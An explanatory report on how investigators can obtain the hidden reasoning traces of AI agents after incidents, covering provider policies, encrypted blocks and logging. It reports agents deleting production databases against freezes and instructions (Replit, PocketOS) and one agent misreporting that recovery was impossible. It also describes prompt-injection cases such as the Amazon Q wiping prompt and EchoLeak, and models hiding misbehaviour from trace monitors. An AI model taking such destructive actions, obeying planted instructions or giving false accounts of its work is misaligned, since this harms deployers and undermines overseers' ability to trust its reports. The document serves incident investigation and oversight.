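# Investigator access to the hidden reasoning of closed AI models

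## What is a hidden reasoning trace, and what could it tell an investigator?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action. The full, unedited text of those steps is called the raw trace, or raw chain of thought. Many AI agents (programs that let a model act on computers through tools such as a browser or a command line) now run on reasoning models. Several providers, the companies that run the models, withhold the raw trace from their customers. A customer may instead get a shorter text about the reasoning, an encrypted copy that it can store and send back but not read, or nothing. The provider holds the readable trace, but may not keep it indefinitely.

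This matters most after an agent has caused harm. The company that put the agent to work (the deployer), the people it harmed and any outside investigator want to know why the agent acted as it did, but they usually cannot read the reasoning trace, the text written closest to the decision.

A raw trace differs from the explanation an ordinary chatbot gives when asked to show its working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) attributes the difference to training. Developers train ordinary output to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model also goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good final results. In the simplest form of this training, nobody scores the reasoning, which changes only because some ways of reasoning lead to better answers. The trace can therefore contain things that training would penalise in the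 answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

### The agent loop

After receiving an instruction, an agent writes some reasoning, calls a tool, gets the result, and repeats these steps until it writes a final message to the user. OpenAI's 2025 tutorial *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives a minimal example. A user asks for the weather in Paris. The model reasons, then calls a weather function with the city's latitude and longitude. The customer's software runs the function and returns the reading, and the model writes that it is 16.3°C. For the reasoning step, the customer receives an identifier and an empty field for a summary. In another request in the tutorial, for a joke, the model produced 148 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 128 of them were reasoning that the customer never saw.

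Working agents produce far more. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, a model may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a response, and it can reason again between tool calls. Some runs are now very long, which creates new problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its pre-release tests had not captured. The company added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

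AI agents often work with no person watching. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an unsupervised agent that starts work when a fault ticket arrives, queries databases, finds unexpected evidence, revises its plan and delivers a diagnosis. The only record of such an agent's reasoning is what the surrounding software captures. If the provider withholds the raw trace, the deployer's software cannot capture its full text.

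### Five records of one run

A transcript is the ordered record of a run. A complete transcript would combine five kinds of text, which have different writers and can help an investigator answer different questions.

| Record | Who writes it | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The deployer and the user, sometimes also the provider | What did people ask the agent to do, and what did they forbid? |
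| Action log | The software around the model, which copies down each tool call and each result | What did the agent do, in what order, and what came back? |
| Raw trace | The model, during the run | What did the model write before each action? |
| Reasoning summary | Usually a separate model that the provider runs | What was the reasoning broadly about? |
| Closing report | The model, at the end of the run | What did the agent tell the user? |

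The closing report is a message to the user and can be wrong about plain facts, though people easily take it for an account of what happened. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told the user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it manually.

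An explanation that the agent gives later, when someone asks for one, is even less direct evidence of why it acted. In a conversation of several turns, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 by default carry forward the inputs and visible outputs but not the reasoning from earlier turns. A user who asks such a model "why did you delete that?" gets a reply based on the instructions, the visible messages and whatever results are still in view, which is roughly the evidence an outsider would have. OpenAI by default gives models in the GPT-5.6 family their earlier reasoning where it is available, so their later explanations have more to draw on. The customer still cannot read that reasoning to check the explanation against it.

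### The deleted table

In a hypothetical example, a small web shop keeps made-up orders in a test database and real orders in a production database. Both databases contain a table named "orders". The shop uses a coding agent whose standing instructions include asking a person before changing anything in production. A developer tells the agent to tidy up the test database.

The action log shows that the agent opened a settings file listing two unlabelled database addresses, then opened a notes file in the project folder. It connected to the second address, looked at a few rows of the "orders" table, all dated that day, and deleted the table. In its closing report, the agent says it tidied the test system and removed one unused table, but the second address was the production database. In the notes file, the developers also find an instruction, which nobody at the shop wrote, to remove "orders"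 from every database before finishing.

Three explanations fit. The agent may have mistaken production for the test system, since rows with the day's date could equally be fresh test data. It may have identified the system correctly and broken the rule. Or it may have obeyed the planted line, an attack called prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. Finding the line does not show that the agent obeyed it, because an agent that ignored it would have left the same five entries.

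A raw trace might separate the three. The wording in this table is invented.

| Explanation | What the raw trace might contain | What the shop should change |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken system | "The second address must be the test database. These orders look like sample data, so I can drop the table." | Label the systems and give the agent credentials that work only on the test system |
| Broken rule | "This is production and I should ask first. Nobody is around and the job has to be finished, so I'll drop it." | Stop relying on a written rule; have software block deletions until a person approves; report the behaviour to the provider |
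| Planted instruction | "According to the notes, I have to remove this table everywhere before I finish." | Treat file contents as untrusted, find out who wrote the line, and check every other agent that read it |

A shop that guesses wrong about the cause may fix the wrong problem. Clear labels won't stop an agent that read the label and went ahead anyway, and a stricter rule does little to stop an attacker who can still write to the project folder.

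An agent without access to production could not have deleted the table under any of the three explanations, so the shop could prevent a repeat without knowing which one is right. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode, none of which depends on knowing why the agent did it. But the separation protects only the database. The shop may also use the agent for invoices or customer email, where it needs real access to be useful, and there it matters whether the agent confuses systems, overrides rules or takes orders from strangers. The provider has an even stronger reason to find out, because its other customers run the same model.

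On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Accounts differ on what went wrong. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

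The agent's own "confession", which the founder, Jer Crane, obtained by questioning it afterwards, supports both accounts. In the AI Incident Database's version, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" (staging is a system for trying out changes) and that it should have asked first. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* quotes another admission, "I ran a destructive action without being asked." Press coverage emphasized these lines. The model produced them after the event in reply to an accusing question, and an investigator cannot use them to tell which account is correct.

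The planted instruction has a precedent too. In July 2025 a hacker got a prompt into a public release of Amazon's coding assistant Q. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reproduced the text, which told the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources. PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's AI security theater* quotes Amazon's statement that a syntax error had kept the code from executing. Because the hacker had described the destruction as cleaning, the commands in the log might have looked like an overzealous clean-up if the attack had worked.

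Nobody knows how common each explanation is. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents. It classes 92 of them as safety failures, meaning that no adversary supplied the trigger, and another 110 as attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. Kumar and colleagues warn that the collection cannot be used to calculate failure rates. The classes are also too coarse for the web shop's purpose, since a system's mistake and its knowing violation of a rule would both count as safety failures.

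*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes more finely, using a scheme adapted from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and system prompt. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. Under this scheme, the mistaken system is a failure to notice or understand, and the broken rule is a failure to choose well. The planted line is a contextual factor that could do damage only if the agent also made a cognitive error.

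Ezell and colleagues count reasoning traces among the few kinds of information that can help an investigator with all three groups of causes. The user's prompt, by comparison, helps only with context. The researchers use "cognitive error" as a label for a visible flaw in output or behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. Similarly, saying that the web shop's agent "knew" the rule means that the rule appeared in the model's reasoning before the model acted against it.

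Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as a case study. This flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot meant that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories did not make clear whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the reasoning traces, along with detailed logs and documentation of the defences. The same question arises under the third explanation in the web shop example. An agent that mistakes the planted line for a colleague's note needs a better way to tell who is speaking, which is a different fault from flagging the line as suspicious and deleting the table anyway.

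### Access and truth

Whether a trace is accurate is a separate question from whether an investigator can read it. Access depends on interfaces, contracts, law and what the provider has kept, but no contract can guarantee accuracy, which depends on the model. The web shop might obtain the complete trace and find a plausible paragraph about sample data, even though the planted line led the model to delete the table. Or the provider might hold an accurate account that the shop never sees.

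An investigator wants faithfulness, the degree to which a trace states the factors that actually produced the action. A faithful trace can contain false statements. If the agent deleted the table because it mistook the second address for the test system, the sentence "this is the test database" is false but correctly gives the reason for the deletion. An unfaithful trace may contain only correct statements but omit the factor that led to the action. Monitorability, a looser standard, is how well a reader can use the trace to detect or predict a given behaviour, even if the trace is not fully faithful.

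The way models are built gives a reason to expect some faithfulness. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which computes each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a lower one only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads it in again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of steps that each depend on earlier ones has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. They argue that people can understand this text by default because models first learn to write from human language. They also cite cases where models wrote incriminating reasons in it, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

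The argument applies to hard tasks, and even for those it shows only that some of the reasoning will appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues describe traces as incomplete, and Ezell and colleagues, who argue for collecting them, give a similar warning. Where a task does not require written reasoning, the trace is informative only if the model tends to write down its reasons anyway. The web shop's agent may have needed the trace to work through two unlabelled addresses and a list of tables. But deleting a table takes one short command, and disregarding a rule or trusting a line in a file is a small enough step that the model could have taken it without writing anything down.

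## Why do providers withhold the raw trace?

OpenAI hid the raw trace from the start, when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought", *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of misbehaviour, such as manipulating the user. OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages, and partly made up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer and by showing a model-written summary. Developers who used the API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) paid for reasoning tokens that they could not see. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), called the decision "a big step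 backwards" for anyone who needs to know how a model handled a complex prompt.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite course on 20 January 2025, when it released R1, which it rated on par with o1, as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek (2025) chose the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs. According to the English version of its press release in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, API customers could also get the chain of thought itself.

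Anthropic also began by showing the trace, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) argued that a visible trace helps users check answers, and reported that Anthropic's researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. But it called the display a research preview and made no promises for later models. Claude 4 followed on 22 May with summaries written by a smaller model. At first, Anthropic expected to summarise only about 5% of traces and show the rest in full, and customers who needed raw text could ask the sales team about a "Developer Mode". Now, according to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*, the text that customers see is "never the raw chain of thought", and the newer models don't return even a summary by default.

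Google withdrew its traces in stages. By May 2025 its API had not returned raw traces for some months, but developers could still read them in AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out models. On 23 May, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) announced that summaries would now appear in both places. VentureBeat quoted a developer who could no longer "accurately diagnose any issues" without the raw text. Logan Kilpatrick, who according to TechIssuesToday wrote Google's longer reply in the forum thread *Massive Regression*, agreed that the value of raw traces "is clear" and could imagine them becoming a critical requirement as models do more of their work inside the reasoning steps. In February 2026 Google still described traces as "typically summarized" before they reach users.

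### Distillation

Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training their models on its reasoning. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over rivals distilling a company's models without permission.

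A trace is better training material than a bare answer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A model trained on that answer learns one fact. The reasoning also gives the steps: 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly seven times 21. A model trained on many texts of this kind can learn the method and apply it to other numbers. The original developer paid for long reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well, whereas a copier pays for a set of questions and a much cheaper round of training. DeepSeek demonstrated this kind of training by distilling its own model, R1, into six smaller ones, and claimed that the two largest matched o1-mini, the smaller version of o1.

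Withholding the trace does not stop distillation, since a rival can still train on answers and actions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Decoder's breakdown, MiniMax made more than 13 million of the requests, targeting agentic programming and tool use, much of which is visible in what an agent does. DeepSeek, which targeted the reasoning steps in particular, made just over 150,000, about 1% of the total. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter.

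Providers can reply that rivals' efforts to get traces show how valuable the traces are. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning, and said its systems had recognised the attack in real time. Some Claude models now refuse requests to put their reasoning into the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". If providers published raw traces, copiers would no longer have to coax them out or reconstruct them. Withholding traces therefore probably makes copying harder, though it is unclear by how much.

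Preventing distillation is a weak reason to withhold a trace from an investigator. Distillation requires many traces, and someone looking into the web shop's deleted table wants the trace of only one run. Given the fake accounts, a provider might reasonably fear that a rival would pose as a victim. But staging accidents would be a slow way to collect training data, and the provider could check who was asking and forbid copying.

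### Harmful and confusing text

OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, one it had not trained to follow its rules. Anthropic published the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had similar worries. It had not given the reasoning the "character training" that shapes Claude's answers, so users would find the text colder, and some of the thoughts would be wrong or half-finished. In rare cases the trace might contain dangerous material about weapons or cyber attacks. People trying to get round the model's refusals (jailbreaking) might also learn how from the trace.

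Anthropic's design for Claude 3.7 Sonnet addresses most of this well. When a trace turned harmful, the company encrypted that part, put a notice in its place and left the rest readable. Confusing text is even easier to handle, since a provider can show the summary first and let those who want the full trace open it. Kilpatrick thought summaries were an improvement in the consumer app, where very few people read the reasoning, but he accepted the case for giving developers the raw text. Another reply on Google's behalf in *Massive Regression* conceded that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" needed for debugging.

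Selective encryption depends on a filter that catches the dangerous passages, and a miss could do more harm as models become more capable. Anthropic warned in February 2025 that its safety concerns would be "particularly acute" for more capable versions. A filter may also do little to stop jailbreakers, who can learn from a harmless-looking passage that explains why the model refused. When Anthropic switched to summaries three months later, it gave the reason as "better securing our models" (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). Its current documentation gives the reason as "preventing misuse". Either phrase could cover jailbreaking, distillation or both.

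An investigator doesn't need protection from unpleasant or muddled text. If an agent has attacked someone's computers, the passage where it planned the attack is the evidence.

### Passwords and personal data

An agent's trace can easily contain passwords and personal data, though neither OpenAI's o1 announcement nor Anthropic's post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentions either. If the settings file in the web shop example had also held passwords, the model might have copied one into its reasoning while working out which to use.

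In a small 2026 demonstration described in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number, then sent the encrypted reasoning block that the API returned to a new session on a different account. There the model produced the number without anyone asking for it, so the block had contained the number. When the original instructions were to keep a secret, the model mostly did so even after the transfer, but in August 2026 other researchers turned the idea into a working attack.

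This is a weak reason for keeping the trace from the deployer, because the secrets in it mostly come from the deployer's own prompts, files and databases, and the action log already holds much of the same material. The reason is stronger when someone else would read the trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for developers who run its open-weight models, warns that a trace can reveal the developer's private instructions to the people using the product. An outside investigator of the web shop might see its customers' names and addresses.

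Investigators in other fields redact such material. For an agent's trace, redaction should replace each secret with a consistent label, such as "password A", because the investigator may need to know which credential the agent chose, but not the password itself.

### The pressure to make traces look good

OpenAI's remaining reason is that it wants to monitor traces for misbehaviour. It argued in 2024 that this works only if the model can write freely, so it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace. If users saw the ugly passages that result, they would complain and post screenshots, and the company would be tempted to train the model not to write them. Such training may teach the model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it, which OpenAI later found can happen when the trace is strongly supervised.

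Hiding the trace removes much of the temptation to train a model's reasoning to be polite, because users see a summary instead. The provider can make the summaries as polite as it likes without training the reasoning model, which at Anthropic never receives them. Anthropic has also raised the more speculative worry that models might start to hide some of their reasoning if they learn during training that it will be displayed.

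A company can show the trace and still resist this pressure, as Anthropic did when it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces without applying its character training to them. Training can also reach a hidden trace by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's finding that graders, the models that score a transcript during reinforcement learning, had access to the reasoning in some training runs for its recent models. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. Still, a company is more likely to give in to the pressure if users can see the traces and constantly complain about them, which is a fair argument for not showing raw traces to the public.

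OpenAI's argument is a much weaker reason to refuse an investigator who has agreed to keep the trace confidential. The pressure comes from a large audience whose approval the company wants. An investigator reads a few traces after the event and cannot post them, and their opinion of the text affects the model only if the provider trains on it. OpenAI also assumes that somebody will read the trace. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If OpenAI's staff and monitoring software can read traces for signs of misbehaviour without spoiling them, an investigator with the same purpose can too.

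However, investigations could bring the pressure back in two other ways. First, if the web shop's trace showed the agent knowingly breaking the rule, that passage might cost the provider far more in a lawsuit than a rude remark in a chat window would, and the provider would have a strong motive to train future models not to write such things. Second, excerpts in an investigator's report could end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn that people read their reasoning.

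Both dangers are reasons to attach conditions to access. The provider could promise not to train against what investigators find, and let investigators check what text its graders received. Investigators could limit what they quote and would have to guard the traces against theft. Refusing all access would also remove the liability pressure, but only because the people harmed would not have the evidence.

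### Open-weight models

OpenAI does offer the raw trace of its gpt-oss models, which it publishes as open weights. Its guidance says that whoever runs these models can use the trace for analysis and safety research. It asks developers not to show the trace to end users and recommends showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful content. The data format has separate fields for the summary and the raw text. OpenAI adds that its hosted models, which it runs itself and sells access to, "will not offer this feature for the time being".

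If the web shop's agent had run on gpt-oss, the shop could have stored the raw trace next to the action log without asking anyone. It would have had to save the trace deliberately, because developers are advised to drop earlier reasoning from the model's input after the model's final message. Software that keeps only the current conversation would therefore lose it.

With a hosted OpenAI model, the same shop gets at most a summary. In its gpt-oss guidance, OpenAI's reason for hiding raw traces is that they could expose end users to harmful text or private instructions. That cannot explain why the shop itself may not read the trace, since it still runs the agent and could keep the raw text from its users. Competition is a better explanation, because OpenAI sells its hosted models, while a rival can already download gpt-oss and has less to gain from its traces. Security may also account for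 part of the difference, since the traces of more capable models could help attackers more.

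## What can the company that deployed the agent see?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all withhold the raw reasoning trace from ordinary API customers. For each step an agent takes, they may instead send up to three things: a reasoning summary, an encrypted reasoning block, and a count of reasoning tokens. Which of these the customer receives depends on the model, the interface and a few settings, which a developer may have chosen months before the incident.

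OpenAI gives customers a summary of a model's reasoning only if they ask for one in the request, and some must first verify their organisation, according to its developer guide, which by 22 November 2026 used GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples. Anthropic's guide, as of 25 November, states that its newer models return an empty "thinking" field unless the request asks for a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries as optional. xAI uses the name SpaceXSI in its latest documentation, including *Reasoning*, updated on 23 November. In the example there, by contrast, Grok 4.7 streams a summary without any special setting.

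| Model | Summary | Encrypted block | Reasoning-token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | On request | Automatic if OpenAI stores nothing; otherwise an identifier for the stored reasoning | Separate figure |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and newer | On request | In every thinking block | Part of the output total |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | On request | Attached to tool calls, sometimes to other output | Separate figure |
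| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | Yes | In every reply from the newer Responses interface; never in the older Chat Completions | Separate figure |
| Open-weight model on the shop's own server | Not needed, because the shop has the raw trace | None | The shop can count for itself |

Google has since added Gemini 4 models such as Argon and Neon, and the details may differ for those. Even with Gemini 3, a company that asks for summaries may not get them. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese guide to one of its newer interfaces, says that every reasoning step has an encrypted signature, but that the summary may be empty, for instance if the model reasoned very little.

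People can easily mistake a summary for the trace. Summaries are usually written in the first person, and Anthropic puts them in the "thinking" field. In its cloud documentation, Google tells users of Agent Studio, its web tool, that they can view the "full thinking process", but further down it describes the same display as a summary.

Some Claude models also write progress updates, which are short notes between tool calls about what the model has just found and will do next. The model writes them for the person watching, and Anthropic returns a shortened version. If the customer has asked for summaries, progress updates arrive in the same kind of block as summarised reasoning, with nothing to distinguish the two. An investigator who finds a sentence just before a deletion may therefore be reading a status message rather than a summary of the model's reasoning.

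The token count shows how much the model wrote. In an example from Google, Gemini used 886 thinking tokens on the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0. An investigator can't learn from the count what the model wrote, but can learn that there is hidden text to ask for.

An empty Claude thinking block means that the model reasoned but Anthropic withheld the text. If there is no block, the model may have acted without reasoning first, which it can do on simple requests. Alternatively, the developer may have turned reasoning off, or the agent software may have discarded the block.

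### Why encrypted blocks exist

A language model retains no information between requests. When an agent calls a tool, the model stops, and the request that returns the result has to supply everything the model needs to continue, including the reasoning that led to the call. OpenAI can store this material, in which case the customer's software sends the identifier of the previous response instead. OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention to customers whose rules forbid leaving data with a supplier. According to Google, the Gemini API treats every request independently, whatever the customer's rules.

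In these cases the reasoning has to travel through the customer's computers, so the provider encrypts it first. Google's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted reasoning to a "save state", like a saved position in a video game. It traces this through an example in which a user asks an agent to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure.

1. The agent software sends the request to Gemini, with descriptions of the two tools. The model asks to check the flight, and its reply carries an encrypted block, A.
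2. The software looks up the flight, which is delayed and leaves at noon. It sends Gemini the original request, the tool call with block A still attached, and the result. Google's server restores the earlier reasoning from A, and the model asks for a taxi at 10 a.m. This reply carries a second block, B.
3. The software books the taxi and sends everything again, now with both blocks and the booking confirmation. The model can then write its closing message.

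The software handles block A in all three steps but can't read it. If A is missing from a later request, Gemini 3 models return an error. When the model makes several tool calls at once, only the first carries a block, so a call without one doesn't necessarily mean that somebody deleted it.

Returning the reasoning also makes the agent work better. OpenAI measured an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks. This gives developers a reason to keep the blocks until a job finishes, but not afterwards.

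Under Zero Data Retention, the customer's encrypted block may be the only surviving copy of the reasoning. OpenAI explained in a 2025 tutorial that its server decrypts the returned block in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. The server immediately encrypts any new reasoning and sends it to the customer, and OpenAI retains nothing. If the web shop's agent had run this way and the shop had deleted its blocks, neither the shop nor OpenAI could recover the reasoning.

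A developer can easily stop SpaceXSI from storing a reasoning trace without meaning to. Grok 4.7 sends encrypted blocks by default, and SpaceXSI may keep its own copy of the trace. If the developer's request explicitly asks for the block, SpaceXSI does not store the trace, even though the block would have been sent anyway. A customer with strict privacy rules probably wants this, but it leaves an investigator with one fewer copy.

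### The log record for the deleted table

Suppose the web shop's agent ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI stored nothing, but the shop had switched on summaries and saved everything its software sent and received. The record of the step in which the agent deleted the "orders" table might look like this. The contents are invented, but the parts match what OpenAI's API returns and what the shop's own software would add.

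| Part of the record | Contents | What the shop can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Standing instructions, the developer's message, and all earlier tool calls, results and encrypted blocks | Everything the model had in front of it, except the text inside the blocks |
| Reasoning summary | "Finishing the clean-up. The orders table looks unused, so I'll remove it." | Roughly what the reasoning was about |
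| Encrypted block | About 2,500 apparently random characters | Nothing about the content |
| Reasoning tokens | 412 | The model wrote the equivalent of about 300 words before it acted |
| Tool call | Connect to the second address and delete "orders" | The exact command and its target |
| Tool result | Deletion confirmed at 14:02:11 | The command worked, and when |
| Removed reasoning | None reported | The API had not taken away any earlier reasoning |

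This summary would fit all three explanations of the deletion. The 412 tokens behind it might separate them, but they are in the block.

If the shop had never switched on summaries, the second row would be empty. Switching them on later would not fill it in, because the setting applies only to requests sent with it. If the software had also discarded the blocks, the shop would know that the model wrote 412 tokens but would have no copy of them in any form. Many programs save only messages and tool calls. If the shop's software did the same, the token count would be missing too, and the shop would have only the action log.

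The last row of the table matters because, from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning from the model's input if the customer's software has edited an earlier part of the conversation. Suppose the agent worked out at its third step that the second address was production, and the shop's software then shortened an earlier tool result to save space. The API would drop the reasoning that followed the edited result, so the agent would reach the deletion without its earlier reasoning that the address was production. The "input_transformations" field in OpenAI's response reports such removals and their cause. If the shop had saved this field, it would support the mistaken-system explanation, even if nobody had read the trace.

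OpenAI also removes reasoning when the customer switches to another family of models or a less capable one, among other cases. Newer Claude models have similar rules. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed, unless the developer has chosen to let the affected reasoning blocks be dropped, in which case the response lists them. But when a request contains blocks from an unconnected account, the API drops them and continues without an error, so the shop's log might not clearly show that the agent had lost part of its reasoning.

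### How records get lost

Defaults have changed quickly. In June 2026, customers who stored nothing with OpenAI still had to ask for encrypted blocks in every request, according to *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide. The June version of xAI's guide, *Reasoning*, describes the same rule for Grok 4.3. Logs of incidents from that period may therefore contain no blocks simply because the developer did not know about the option.

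Customers who let OpenAI store their responses may not be able to get encrypted copies of them through the API. One customer reported this problem in an undated forum thread, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*. The customer wanted to resume conversations after 30 days, which suggests that the stored responses would be gone by then. OpenAI may have changed this since, but a deployer that relies on the provider's storage should still find out how long it lasts, because an accident may be discovered weeks later.

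The risk is greater in long runs because agent software often replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when it gets too long for the model, a step called compaction. If the software keeps no other record, the early blocks and the messages around them are lost, possibly including the moment when the agent first misread its task. The shop can avoid this by saving each request and response to a separate log as soon as it arrives.

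The company can also lose blocks through careless filtering. Passages that Anthropic encrypts for safety reasons arrive as separate "redacted" blocks, even for customers who have summaries switched on. Anthropic warns that code which keeps only blocks labelled "thinking" will silently drop the redacted blocks. An investigator may well want to ask about these most, since something in them triggered a safety filter.

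Even a customer who sets everything up correctly can lose summaries. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped returning summaries for requests that used to produce them, although another way of calling the same model still worked. This is a single report and the cause of the failure is unclear, but an alert for empty summary fields would be an easy precaution.

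Many companies never touch these settings because they buy a finished agent. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes how McCanna opened the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his machine and found a 600-character signature in place of the reasoning text. With other products, the agent's maker may receive the API's responses on its own servers and decide what to pass on, so the company might not get even the signature.

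PocketOS, which lost its production database in April 2026, was in this position because it used Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6. Under Anthropic's current settings, that model reasons before acting only if the software turns reasoning on, and it then returns a summary of the reasoning by default. Cursor would normally have made those choices. A company in PocketOS's place should therefore ask the agent's maker for the full API responses before approaching the model's provider.

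### Buying the model through a cloud company

A deployer that buys a model through a cloud company, such as Amazon or Google, may get almost the same records as one that buys from the developer. AWS's *Thinking encryption* shows Claude returning both ordinary and redacted thinking blocks through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. AWS suggests hiding the redacted blocks from users, which is harmless as long as the log keeps them.

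A company that uses Grok through Google loses more information. Google's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes a response with a reasoning-token count but no separate field for reasoning text. Its example is Grok 4.1 Fast, a much older model than Grok 4.7, so Google may return more for current models. Still, a deployer cannot assume that a setting in the developer's guide works the same way through a reseller.

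Most Claude blocks work on Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, whichever of the three the customer got them from. But blocks from four recent models (Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2) work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, on AWS or on Google Cloud. It says the restriction helps prevent a shared or leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside. This mostly helps an investigation, because the web shop could give an outside expert its complete logs, including the blocks, with less risk of revealing any passwords in the agent's reasoning.

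The restriction could also cause problems for a shop that closes the affected account after an accident and starts again elsewhere. Its agents could no longer use the old blocks, and the shop might find it harder to show the provider that the blocks were its own. Keeping the old account open but revoking its access keys avoids both problems.

A reseller also makes it harder to know whom to ask. The shop's contract may be with Amazon or Google, while the model's developer understands the trace best. Which company stored anything, and which can decrypt a block, may depend on the service, so the shop should ask both before the evidence expires.

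### Asking the provider to read a block

The deployer should not try to extract the hidden text. Anthropic's terms prohibit illicit distillation, and an attempt to extract reasoning can look much like it, whatever the motive. Anthropic also tells developers not to interpret or parse the encrypted field. Asking the agent to recite its reasoning is no substitute, because some Claude models refuse and any answer would be an account produced after the fact.

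Unlike the deployer, the provider can recover the original reasoning. Anthropic's server does this by decrypting the signature whenever a customer sends a block back. The developer guides describe this as an automatic step that lets the model continue its work. The same step could in principle produce a readable copy for an investigator, as long as the provider keeps the key. Showing the text to a person is a separate decision that involves the provider's lawyers as well as its engineers, and its fear of copying.

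McCanna says that full reasoning output requires an enterprise agreement, but he gives no details. Anthropic says that no display setting returns the raw trace, which leaves open whether a large customer could negotiate access. A deployer that expects to need the raw trace should negotiate access in the contract, before an accident gives the provider a reason to be cautious. The contract would have to specify who may read the text, how quickly they can get it, and how long blocks remain decryptable, particularly after the provider retires the model that produced them.

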